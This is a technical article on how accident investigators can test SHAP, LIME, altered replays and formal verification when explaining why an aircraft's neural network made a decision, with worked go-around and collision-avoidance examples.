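A low score here does not necessarily mean the explanation is wrong. The earlier model adds 20 metres of stopping distance for each knot of tailwind. If the aircraft lands in calm air and the reference is also calm air, the tailwind contributes nothing to the prediction. SHAP would correctly give it zero, but would score lower because the weight of 20 is large. An investigator might need the SHAP value to see what raised this prediction, or the weight to see what a little more tailwind would have done.

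### Whether a second run gives the same answer

LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same network and input can give different explanations. In the tests on network traffic, researchers ran each method repeatedly and compared the top features across runs. They divided the number of features that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in either. For the neural network, SHAP averaged 1.00 across four datasets and LIME averaged 0.63. LIME scored 1.00 on two of the datasets, so it must have averaged about 0.26 on the other two, which is close to the 0.25 that two lists of five features would score if they shared two.

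*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) found a similar contrast in energy systems. LIME's explanations were very consistent for a network that detected faults, but varied more for one that predicted the energy use of buildings, particularly near the boundaries between building types. The researchers measured stability over K runs as

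stability = 1 − (1/K) · Σ ‖wₖ − w̄‖ / ‖w̄‖

where wₖ is the list of LIME coefficients from run k, w̄ is their average, and ‖ ‖ is the length of the list treated as a vector. Suppose one run gives the tailwind 0.3 and the wet runway 0.4, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.2. The averages are 0.4 and 0.3, and the stability is 0.72. That may sound acceptable, but the two runs name different leading factors.

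SHAP varies in the same way when it uses random samples. In the go-around example, excess speed gets a credit of 0.6 in half of the possible orders and 0 in the other half. The average of n random orders has a typical error of 0.3/√n:

| Random orders | Typical error in the attribution of 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 |

With 10 orders, about three in four estimates would rank one of speed and the tailwind above the other, although their exact values are equal. Halving the error takes four times as many runs of the network.

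When a model has few features, analysts can deal with this variation by calculating exact Shapley values, as Krishna and colleagues did. Otherwise they can enlarge the sample until the attributions stop changing. For a credit network with 20 features, Krishna and colleagues settled on 3,000 samples for both Kernel SHAP and LIME. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2021), Slack and colleagues proposed versions of LIME and SHAP that give a range for each attribution, so a reader can see whether two features are too close to rank.

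A common shortcut is to fix the seed, the number that starts the computer's random sequence. Every run then gives the same answer, which helps another laboratory reproduce the calculation. But fixing the seed also hides the variation, because a different seed might have ranked another feature first. An accident report should therefore give results from many seeds. None of these remedies makes an explanation faithful, since a method can repeat the same mistake exactly.

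### What an investigator would need before citing an attribution

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should stop asking whether a method is faithful in every case, because every explanation simplifies and someone will always find a counterexample. They suggest measuring whether it is faithful enough for a particular task, or for a particular group of similar inputs. This suits investigators, who need to explain one decision by one network. Before citing an attribution as evidence, they would need to show that:

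- they calculated it on the network that was on the aircraft, after a replay that reproduced the recorded output;
- the leading features stay the same with different seeds, larger samples and other reasonable reference data;
- changing those features to values that could really have occurred moves the output as the explanation predicts, and changing low-ranked or randomly chosen features moves it much less;
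- the method finds the right reason in similar networks with deliberately planted faults, including when the output is wrong.

The last condition lets investigators estimate the method's error rate. If it finds the right reason in 59 planted faults out of 59, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time on faults of that kind. If it succeeds in ten out of ten, they can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 26% of the time. The planted faults would also have to resemble the suspected one, because success on sunlit images is weak evidence that the method works on hazy ones.

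Investigators should decide on the tests and the pass marks before they see the attributions. Otherwise they could try several methods and references until one gave the answer they expected.

No known published study has met these conditions for a learned function on board an aircraft. Nguyen and colleagues tested explanations carefully on engine data, but the engines were simulated, the function was maintenance planning and the methods did not include SHAP or LIME. They state that their work does not certify any model for use on an engine in service.

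## Why SHAP and LIME can give the wrong account of a decision

An attribution can mislead an investigator even when the software calculates it exactly, because SHAP and LIME depend on choices that the network does not determine. For example, the go-around network calculates a score of 0.1 + 0.6AB + 0.2C, where A is excess speed, B is a tailwind and C is a wet runway, and advises a go-around at 0.5 or more. All three were present on the flight under investigation, so the score was 0.9. With a reference of correct speed, no tailwind and a dry runway, SHAP gave A and B 0.3 each and C 0.2.

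### How the reference flights change the ranking

Suppose the investigator uses the airline's past flights as the reference. Half of them had both excess speed and a tailwind, and half had neither. One in ten landed on a wet runway, whatever the speed and wind. Their average score is

0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

so SHAP now has 0.9 − 0.42 = 0.48 to divide. The wet runway gets 0.2 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.18. If SHAP switches on excess speed before the tailwind, the average score does not change, because half of the reference flights have a tailwind and AB still averages 0.5. If it switches on the tailwind first, excess speed then raises the average of AB from 0.5 to 1 and the score by 0.3. The attribution is the average of 0 and 0.3, which is 0.15, and the tailwind gets the same.

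The wet runway has moved from last place to first, although neither the network nor the flight has changed. The ranking also depends on how the analyst draws values from the past flights. The figure of 0.15 is based on drawing absent values of speed and tailwind from the same past flight. If the analyst draws them separately, AB averages only 0.25 over the reference, A and B get 0.225 each, and the wet runway is last again. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses a similar product of two features to show that the two ways of drawing values give different totals.

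They conclude that SHAP's uniqueness proof has no practical meaning because SHAP has so many versions. They also found a gap in the proof. Lundberg and Lee claimed that only the Shapley value has local accuracy, missingness and consistency. But a method that always switches on speed, then the tailwind, then the wet runway also has all three properties, and it gives these features credit of 0, 0.6 and 0.2. To rule it out, the proof must also assume symmetry, which means that features with interchangeable roles get equal credit.

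Deep SHAP's results can also depend on the order in which a network does its calculations. Sundararajan and Najmi use the example of a function that multiplies three inputs, each of which is 1 in the case to be explained and 0 in the reference. The exact Shapley values are 1/3 each. Deep SHAP gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies the first two inputs first, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies the last two first, even though both networks compute the same function.

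Defenders of SHAP reply that each reference sets up a different comparison and so suits a different question. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) argues that the person who wants the explanation should therefore choose the reference deliberately. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a reference can match the real case on everything a person could not have changed. The crew could not change the wind or the runway, so the reference would be the same approach at the correct speed, which scores 0.3.

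| Question | A: too fast | B: tailwind | C: wet runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why 0.9, when an approach with none of the three scores 0.1? | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Why 0.9, when past flights average 0.42? | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Why 0.9, when the same approach at the correct speed scores 0.3? | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The rows do not contradict each other, so the reply is sound as long as the accident report states the reference.

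Some of the references that SHAP compares a decision against are also poor choices. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that there may be no real case with the average score. The go-around network can only return 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9, so no flight scores the average of 0.42. If the reference is all zeros, the meaning of zero can be arbitrary, as Chen and colleagues illustrate in their 2022 review of Shapley algorithms. For a network that received the outside temperature, zero would mean a much colder day in Fahrenheit than in Celsius.

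Using past flights as the reference can also hide a hazard. If every crew at the airline approached too fast, excess speed would be present in all the reference flights, and SHAP would attribute none of the network's output to it, even though an investigator looking for unsafe habits would want to know about it.

### Sensors that rise and fall together

The network now receives a fourth input, G, which is 1 when the groundspeed is too high. In the airline's records, G always equals A, but the network ignores G.

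It seems reasonable to require that an explanation give no credit to an input the network ignores, and that it not depend on the network's response to flights that could not happen. Kumar and colleagues argue that SHAP cannot meet both requirements when features are related, and that which one it fails depends on how it fills in absent features.

The conditional version uses only past flights that match the features already present, so in these records any one of A, B and G determines the other two. The first one SHAP switches on raises the average score by 0.3, and the other two then add nothing. Each comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets 0.1. Groundspeed, which the network ignored, gets as much credit as the excess speed it used.

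If the analyst drops G from the list, A and B go back to 0.15 each, although the network's output is unchanged. Kumar and colleagues show that this is a general problem with redundant features. The analyst has to decide which inputs count as separate features, and that decision changes the other features' scores.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the problem with a function that copies its first input and ignores its second, where the two inputs are always equal. When both are 1, the conditional version gives each an attribution of 0.25, even though the second has no effect on the output. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same fault in a model trained on real medical data to predict the progress of diabetes. The model was given ten measurements and ignored seven of them, but conditional attributions gave those seven some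 of the credit.

Measurements with many decimal places add to the problem because they seldom repeat exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if none of a case's values occurs anywhere else in the data, a conditional calculation on the raw records gives every feature the same attribution. If 0.48 were divided among four such measurements, each would get 0.12, however the network used it. Analysts can avoid this by accepting near matches, but then they have to decide how close a match must be.

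The conditional version is especially hard to apply to accident flights. Suppose a blocked sensor had falsely indicated excess airspeed while the groundspeed was normal. A would be 1 and G would be 0, and no past flight would match that combination. To continue, an analyst would have to guess what such a flight would look like.

The marginal version, which ignores whether the input values fit together, correctly gives groundspeed no credit for the decision. But it runs the network on impossible flights, such as one with excess airspeed and normal groundspeed in unchanged wind. This does no harm for groundspeed, because the network ignores it, but it does matter for flights with excess speed and no tailwind, which are possible but absent from the airline's records.

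A second network whose score is 0.1 + 0.6A + 0.2C gives the same scores as the original on every past flight, because A and B always agree in the records.

| Network's score | A: too fast | B: tailwind | C: wet runway | G: groundspeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.6AB + 0.2C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.1 + 0.6A + 0.2C | 0.30 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

The marginal attributions differ only because the networks respond differently to a fast approach without a tailwind. Kumar and colleagues object that a network has learned little about inputs missing from its training data, so its response to them may not help explain a normal case. *InstaSHAP* (2025) repeats a related criticism, that baseline and marginal methods emphasize the model's algebra too much and the structure of the data too little.

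Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version because it concerns the numbers a network receives, not the real quantities they represent. An engineer can change one number while holding the others fixed, and the resulting output shows how the network behaves. This requires no causal knowledge beyond the fact that the inputs produce the output. On this view, Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP by the conditional average but right to use the marginal average in their software, although they regarded it as an approximation.

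Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models, where marginal attributions came closer to the right answer. These tests are weaker evidence than they look, because the "right answer" was each feature's weight multiplied by its distance from the average, which is also the formula for marginal Shapley values in a linear model. Anyone who preferred the conditional version would reject that definition.

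In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values depends on the purpose, and they give an example for each. In one, they trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of SHAP value, then reset up to ten of them to the average, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. An applicant who wants to know what to change therefore needs the marginal values, which are true to the model.

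The other example used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because the model used some genes and made little use of others that carried similar information. A biologist who wants to know which genes matter needs an explanation that is true to the data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still uses the distinction to compare the two versions on US census data.

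Investigators are usually in the same position as the loan applicant, so the marginal version again suits them better. The conditional version could still help to show that a network relies on something indirectly. For example, a network with no input for the airport might identify it from the runway's elevation and length.

The marginal version still relies on impossible flights. Chen, Janizek and colleagues describe independent features as the best case for attribution, because both versions then agree, but airspeed, groundspeed, weight and flap setting are far from independent. An investigator can reduce the problem by treating closely linked sensors as one feature and switching them together. This keeps airspeed and groundspeed consistent with each other, but it doesn't show which of the two the network used.

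These failures can all happen by accident, but Salih and colleagues warn that biased models can also make SHAP and LIME give misleading explanations, and a developer could deliberately build such a model.

### Credit for a feature that could not change the advice

The go-around network's score is above 0.5 whenever excess speed and a tailwind occur together and below 0.5 otherwise, so the wet runway never changes its advice. Yet SHAP assigns the wet runway 0.2, a quarter of the total. A reader would be wrong to take this as the wet runway's share of the reason for the advice.

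The usual remedy is to explain the network's advice instead of its score. The analyst replaces the score with 1 if the advice is to go around and 0 otherwise, then recalculates the Shapley values with the all-zero reference.

| What SHAP explains | A: too fast | B: tailwind | C: wet runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| The advice, with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The advice, with a threshold of 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

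The last row shows what would have happened if the designers had set the threshold at 0.8. The wet runway would then have been as necessary as the other two features, because without it the score would have been 0.7. The score's attributions are the same for both thresholds, so they cannot show which features were necessary for the advice.

This remedy needs care when the network failed to give advice. Suppose an aircraft approaches too fast on a wet runway without a tailwind. The score is 0.3 and the crew get no advice. The all-zero reference produces no advice either, so SHAP has no difference to divide among the inputs and all three attributions are zero. An investigator has to choose a reference that produces the advice, such as the same approach with a tailwind. SHAP then attributes −1 to the missing tailwind, which correctly identifies why the network gave no advice.

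Huang and Marques-Silva make the stronger claim that Shapley values can mislead even when they explain a yes/no output and are calculated exactly. They use logic to test whether a feature matters, looking for the smallest sets of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets, and irrelevant otherwise. For the go-around advice, excess speed and a tailwind together form the only such set, so the wet runway is irrelevant.

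*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that, for some functions, an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero Shapley value while a relevant one gets zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in yes/no functions with any number of variables.

A stricter go-around network shows how this can happen. It advises a go-around if the aircraft is too fast, there is a tailwind, or the runway is wet. The flight to be explained was too fast, had a tailwind and was approaching a dry runway. Either the excess speed or the tailwind is enough by itself to guarantee the advice, so the dry runway is irrelevant.

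Suppose the reference approach, which also gets the advice, is flown at the correct speed, with no tailwind, to a wet runway. In two of the six orders, SHAP switches the runway to dry first, and the advice disappears until SHAP switches on the excess speed or the tailwind. In the other four orders, the advice never changes. The attributions are therefore 1/6 each for excess speed and the tailwind, and −1/3 for the dry runway, which is the largest in magnitude even though the dry runway is the only one of the three features that did not affect the advice.

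*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that the idea of using Shapley values to explain models is fundamentally flawed. It suggests that the problem comes from counting every combination of features, including some that should not count. In the strict network, the dry runway gets its −1/3 from a combination with the correct speed and no tailwind, which did not occur on this flight.

A defender of SHAP can argue that −1/3 is correct because Shapley values measure how features move the output away from a reference, and the dry runway did remove the reason for the reference flight's warning. Shapley values are not defined to identify which features guaranteed the output. But if we accept this defense, we can't use the values to rank which features mattered, as most readers do.

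The proofs establish that such functions exist for any number of variables, but *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves open how common they are. The practical importance of the result is less certain, because networks trained on flight data might behave this way rarely or often.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* also proposes an alternative score that respects relevance. One way to build such a score is to keep Shapley's averaging but count a combination of features as 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. For the strict network, this gives 1/2 to excess speed, 1/2 to the tailwind and 0 to the dry runway. Establishing the guarantee is difficult because the analyst has to prove that no values of the other features would change the output. Huang and Marques-Silva expect their own score to be efficient to compute for decision trees, but the proof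 is much harder for a large neural network.

### How wide LIME's neighbourhood should be

LIME has no reference flights in SHAP's sense, but its results depend on the width σ, which sets how much distant altered copies count. If a copy has k features switched off and the distance is the ordinary straight-line one, its weight is exp(−k/σ²). Write q for the weight of a copy with one feature off. For the original go-around network, LIME's coefficient for excess speed is then

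0.6 / (1 + q)

and the coefficient for the tailwind is the same. The wet runway's coefficient is 0.2 at every width.

| Width σ | Weight with one feature off, q | Coefficient of A and of B | LIME's score for this flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Very small | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

LIME gives excess speed twice as much weight in the narrowest neighbourhood as in the widest, and both figures are correct summaries. With a wide neighbourhood, LIME averages over all eight combinations of features. Half of these have no tailwind, and without a tailwind excess speed makes no difference to the score. With a very narrow neighbourhood, LIME compares this flight only with copies that lack a single feature, and removing the excess speed lowers the score by 0.6.

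The narrow version fails when there are two sufficient reasons for an output, even though it concerns this flight and fits its score exactly. On the flight for which the strict network gave a warning, removing either the excess speed or the tailwind changes nothing, because the other is still enough to cause the warning. A very narrow neighbourhood gives every feature a weight of zero. A very wide one gives excess speed and the tailwind 0.25 each, but it also gives the dry runway −0.25.

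Narrow neighbourhoods are also hard to sample. If an image is divided into 20 patches, each kept or removed with equal probability, only 21 of the 1,048,576 combinations have at most one patch missing. A run of 1,000 random copies would include any of these only about once in 50 runs. The result would depend on the few copies that happened to be closest to the original, and would change from run to run.

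With measurements, the bins are part of the neighbourhood too, because each coefficient compares the flight's own bin with all the others, as Garreau and von Luxburg showed. Suppose a network's average score rises steadily with the tailwind, from 0.1 in the lowest of four bins to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in the rest. A flight in the second bin gets

0.2 − (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4)/3 = −0.07

and a flight in the third gets +0.07. The minus sign could lead an investigator to think that the network treats a tailwind as reassuring, when more tailwind always raises its score.

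There is no rule for choosing the width. *Provably Robust Model-Centric Explanations for Critical Decision-Making* (Morales, Gisolfi and colleagues, 2021) notes that the correct definition of the neighbourhood is unknown and that people set it by judging whether the explanations are coherent, which is prone to mistakes. The paper describes LIME and SHAP as too brittle for safety-critical uses. An investigator who adjusts the width until the explanation makes sense may choose a plausible explanation over a correct one. It would be safer to publish the results for a range of widths. In the table above, speed and tailwind stay ahead of the wet runway at every width, although the size of their lead varies.

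### A limit on what attributions can reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that better choices of reference or neighbourhood are not enough to solve these problems for one common use of SHAP. People often take a positive attribution to mean that more of the feature would raise the output, and a zero to mean that the feature makes no difference, but neither conclusion follows.

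The two networks below receive only the tailwind. The flight had a tailwind of 5 knots, and the reference is calm air.

| Tailwind | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 knots (reference) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 knots | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| 5 knots (the flight) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6 knots | 0.68 | 0.40 |

When a network has only one feature, SHAP attributes to that feature the whole difference in score between the flight and the reference, which is 0.4 for both networks. One more knot of tailwind would raise Network 1's score but lower Network 2's below 0.5, removing the advice to go around. An investigator who saw only the attribution could not tell which network was on the aircraft.

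The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the average output over the reference data. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the same attribution as it would if its own function were the whole model.

Bilodeau and colleagues then imagine someone who has to decide between two possible behaviours of a network near one input, such as a rising and a falling score, from the attributions alone. Specificity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour when it is present, and sensitivity is the probability of recognising the second. Both are worst cases over all the networks that behave in that way. The theorem states that

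specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than guessing. In the example, any rule based on the figure of 0.4 has to give the same verdict on both networks. If it recognises rising networks 90% of the time, it recognises falling ones at most 10% of the time.

The proof relies on two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and the reference data include values outside the range in question. The second is that the possible networks are varied enough to include ones that behave in either way near the flight and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Reasonably large networks made of the simple units described in the first section satisfy the second assumption. Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any attribution, some network has both.

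The theorem does not apply directly to the go-around network because the network's inputs are yes/no. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for inputs with more than a few possible values. The theorem also does not cover LIME, because LIME is not complete.

The proof covers the worst case, which may be rare in networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and used attributions for 20 cases to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP's accuracy was close to that of guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no better than guessing on the images. There was no way to know in advance where a method would work.

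Some conclusions remain reliable despite the theorem. SHAP still correctly shows that a 5-knot tailwind raised the score by 0.4 compared with calm air. Attributions are reliable for linear models. The gradient, the slope of the output at the actual input, reliably shows the effect of a sufficiently small change. A developer can also restrict the possible networks, for example with a design that guarantees the score never falls as the tailwind rises, which rules out Network 2.

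It is also possible to answer the question by running the network many times on altered inputs. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ ever changes the output by ε or more, and the output can change by at most L for each unit of the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random trials detect such an effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never report one that is not there. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials are enough for a probability of 92%. For ten features changing together, the same precision takes about 20,000 trials, or 20 seconds for a network that runs in a millisecond. The calculation depends on knowing L, which the developer would have to establish for the network on the aircraft.

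## Other ways to establish why a network acted

SHAP and LIME describe a decision as a sum of contributions from the network's inputs. An investigator with a working copy of the network can test more specific questions, such as whether it would have given the same advice in calm air. Designers can also choose a model that people can read, but only before the aircraft enters service.

| Approach | Question it answers | Cost | How it can mislead |
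|---|---|---|---|
| Altered replay | Would the output have changed if this input had been different? | One run of the network for each change | The altered input may describe an impossible flight |
| Formal explanation | Which inputs were enough to guarantee the output? | Minutes to hours, even for small networks and images | The guarantee covers only a chosen range of changes, and other sets of inputs may also be enough |
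| Readable model | Which rule produced the output? | Sometimes lower accuracy | The rules may be too many or too complex to follow |
| Inspection of internal signals | What did the network detect on the way to its output? | Access to the weights and specialist work | A signal may be present without affecting the output |

### Altered replay

In an altered replay, the investigator changes one recorded input and runs the network again. This works only if an unaltered replay has first reproduced the recorded output. In the go-around example, the score is 0.1 + 0.6AB + 0.2C, and the network advises a go-around when the score is above 0.5. Correcting the speed (A = 0) or removing the tailwind (B = 0) lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3 and cancels the advice. Making the runway dry (C = 0) lowers it only to 0.7, so the advice stands. The investigator can get these results without reference flights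 or averaging.

*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) gives a philosophical basis for this kind of test. It draws on James Woodward's account, in which explanations answer "what-would-have-been-different" questions. One thing helps to explain another if intervening on the first would change the second. Researchers often have to infer such effects from past data, but anyone with a copy of a locked network can intervene on its inputs as often as they like.

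Changing one input at a time fails when either of two inputs is enough to produce the output. For the stricter network from the previous section, either excess speed or a tailwind was enough to produce the advice, so an investigator who corrected only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Testing pairs of inputs avoids this mistake.

The size of the change also affects what a replay can show. Reducing a 12-knot tailwind to zero shows whether the tailwind mattered, while trying every value from 0 to 15 knots shows where the advice changes. Morales and colleagues automated a search for the smallest change that reverses a decision. Their program uses a solver to check whether any input close to the real one gets a different answer, and widens the search by 1% each time until it finds one. They tested it on a model of ten decision trees that classified breast tumours from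 30 measurements. In one case, the smallest change they found altered seven measurements at once, which a replay that changes one input at a time could have missed.

They suggest comparing such changes with the accuracy of the sensors. Suppose reducing the tailwind by half a knot would have cancelled a warning, but the wind measurement is accurate only to within 2 knots. Measurement error alone could then have determined whether the crew got the warning. The search can also unhelpfully propose changing something fixed, such as a patient's age or, in aviation, the length of a runway.

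### Alterations that could not happen

Suppose an aircraft approaches at an airspeed of 140 knots with a 10-knot tailwind, so its groundspeed is about 150 knots. On a normal three-degree descent, it loses about 800 feet a minute. If the investigator sets only the tailwind to zero, the inputs become inconsistent, because in calm air at the same airspeed the groundspeed would be about 140 knots and the descent rate about 740 feet a minute.

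Changing only the tailwind shows how the network uses that number, while changing all three numbers shows what it would have advised in calm air. Investigators could need either result, but they have to state which one they are reporting. Sani and colleagues point out that many methods for finding the smallest change treat the inputs as independent, which they usually are not.

Inconsistent inputs are sometimes the right ones to test. If the investigator suspects that a faulty sensor reported a false tailwind, the network would have received contradictory readings. The useful test is to replace the false reading with the true one and leave everything else as recorded.

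Images are harder to alter. Investigators could test whether haze made the traffic detector miss the white glider by removing the haze from the recorded frames, but the network might respond to traces of the editing. To check for this, they could add the haze back with the same software and see whether the network misses the glider again. A test flight with a similar glider in clear air would avoid the editing but would not reproduce the view exactly.

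### When a different output would have changed the flight

Many learned functions affect their own later inputs. One example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that regularly issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looks up each advisory in a table that takes up more than 2 gigabytes, according to *Reluplex* (2017). Because the table is too large for older avionics, researchers also built 45 small neural networks that approximate it in about 3 megabytes.

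Suppose an investigator corrects one input and the network then advises a strong left turn where it originally advised no turn. A drone flying at 100 metres a second and turning at 3 degrees a second would be about 256 metres to the side of its recorded path ten seconds later. The recorded distance and angle to the other aircraft would no longer apply. The network also receives its own previous advisory as an input, so even its next output could differ.

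An altered replay is therefore reliable up to the first changed output that affects the flight. Uber could use its recording of the Tempe crash to show when its revised software would have started braking, because the car's path would have been the same until then. Working out whether the car would have hit Elaine Herzberg required calculating its motion after the braking began.

For an aircraft, this calculation may need a flight simulator and assumptions about how the pilots and other aircraft would have reacted. The investigator should report the result separately from the replay, which is much more certain. General proofs are also difficult. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that the ACAS Xu networks were so complex that researchers had not been able to prove the system would prevent a collision from every starting position.

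### Formal explanations

A formal explanation is a set of inputs that guarantees the output. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls a set S sufficient if the decision stays the same whenever the inputs in S keep their actual values, whatever the other inputs do within a chosen distance ε:

for every x′ with x′ = x on S and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, decision(x′) = decision(x)

The set is minimal if removing any one input breaks the guarantee, as with excess speed and a tailwind in the go-around example.

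Testing examples cannot prove this for real measurements, because an input such as airspeed has far too many possible values. Researchers instead use a solver, a program that treats the network as a set of equations and searches for an input that would change the decision. If it shows that there is none, the guarantee is proved. For the go-around network, with each input free to take any value from 0 to 1, the procedure has three steps:

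1. Let the speed vary and fix the other two inputs. The solver finds that the score falls to 0.3 at the correct speed, so speed stays in the explanation.
2. Let the tailwind vary and fix the other two. The score again falls to 0.3, so the tailwind stays.
3. Let the runway state vary and fix the speed and tailwind. The unit max(0, A + B − 1) outputs 1, which adds 0.6 to the score, and the runway adds between 0 and 0.2. The score is therefore always between 0.7 and 0.9, so the runway state drops out.

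The solver has more work to do when a unit could be either on or off. If speed and tailwind both vary, the unit outputs 0 when A + B is at most 1, and A + B − 1 otherwise. The network is linear in each case, so the solver can easily find its lowest score. But each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Solvers avoid most of this work by first calculating rough limits on the score and splitting the problem into cases only where those limits are too loose.

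#### A network that guides taxiing

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied this procedure to an autonomous-taxiing network that estimates how far an aircraft is from the taxiway centreline, using pictures from a camera on the right wing. Software crops each picture and shrinks it to 27 by 54 grey pixels, which gives the network 1,458 inputs. The network has two hidden layers, with 20 and 10 units, and its average error was 0.82 metres. Because its output is a distance, the proof guarantees that the estimate stays within a chosen tolerance.

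The explanations included the centreline and a more distant line, as one would expect. Some also included empty tarmac at the bottom of the picture, apparently because a line there would have changed the estimate. A person investigating a steering error might not think to check an empty part of the picture.

Wu and colleagues suggest that their explanations, which allowed pixels to change by 5%, show that the estimate would hold despite modest changes in brightness caused by weather. The proof does not establish this, because it lets only the pixels outside the explanation vary, and weather would also change the pixels inside it.

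They also measured how long it took to explain a taxiing image with three other networks, allowing each pixel to change by 3%.

| Network | Hidden layers | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Two layers of 10 units | 2 minutes |
| Larger | Two layers of 30 units | 6 minutes |
| Convolutional, a type common in image recognition | Two layers of four image filters and one layer of 20 units | 2.4 hours |

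On handwritten digits, VeriX took 175 seconds to produce an explanation of 181 pixels on average, while LIME took 9 seconds and selected 433 pixels. These times are acceptable for an investigation, but the networks and images were tiny.

#### Collision-avoidance networks

The ACAS Xu networks suit formal methods because they have few inputs. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) reports formal explanations for all 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. Earlier methods could handle only a few tens of units. Each explanation took five solver calls, one per input, with a limit of 80 minutes per call, so one explanation could take up to 6 hours and 40 minutes. Allowing larger changes to the inputs made the calculations slower.

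If the solver runs out of time while checking an input, the procedure keeps that input in the explanation. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation may contain inputs that do not matter.

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which neither aircraft's speed affected the network's output. The other aircraft was 8 nautical miles directly behind the drone and heading almost the opposite way. With the distance and both angles fixed, the network's output was "clear of conflict" at every speed considered. This makes sense because the two aircraft were flying apart, and specialists in the system confirmed that the result was valid and new to them. An investigator could use a proof like this to rule out a disputed speed measurement as the reason for an advisory.

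#### Current limits

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) extended formal explanations to an image network with about 230,000 units. For handwritten digits of 784 pixels, a standard explanation took 4 hours and contained 452 pixels on average. Because that is more than half the image, the explanation reveals little about what mattered. The solver also failed to find a change that would confirm that any of those pixels mattered.

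They therefore introduced a looser definition that classes each pixel as proved irrelevant, shown to matter, or undecided. Letting the undecided pixels vary as well made it easier to find changes that reversed the decision. The average time fell to 1.2 hours, and the method showed that 207 pixels mattered. For small colour photographs, the time fell from about 7 hours to 1.8 hours. Each average covers only three images.

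A 640 by 360 camera image has 294 times as many pixels as one of the handwritten-digit images. *FAME* (2026) reports that methods based on exact solvers still do not scale to large networks. For now, formal explanations are realistic for functions with a few numerical inputs, but not for a full-size traffic detector.

Even a correct proof depends on the analyst's choices. For one image of a handwritten zero, Wu and colleagues found that no pixel mattered if each could change by only 1%, because no such change could alter the network's answer. When they allowed larger changes, the explanation included more pixels. The solver may also keep an input in the explanation because of a combination of values that could never occur in flight.

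The order in which the solver frees the inputs can also change the explanation. For the strict go-around network, freeing the speed first leaves the tailwind as the whole explanation, while freeing the tailwind first leaves the speed. Either one was enough for the advice, but a reader who saw only one explanation could take it for the only reason. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* describes a complementary calculation that finds the smallest set of inputs whose change could reverse the decision. Here that set contains both speed and tailwind, so correcting only one would not have cancelled the advice.

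### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin suggests that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when a readable model performs equally well. She points out that a separate explanation cannot match a complex model in every case, because if it did, people could use the explanation and discard the model. She also argues that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data are tables of meaningful measurements.

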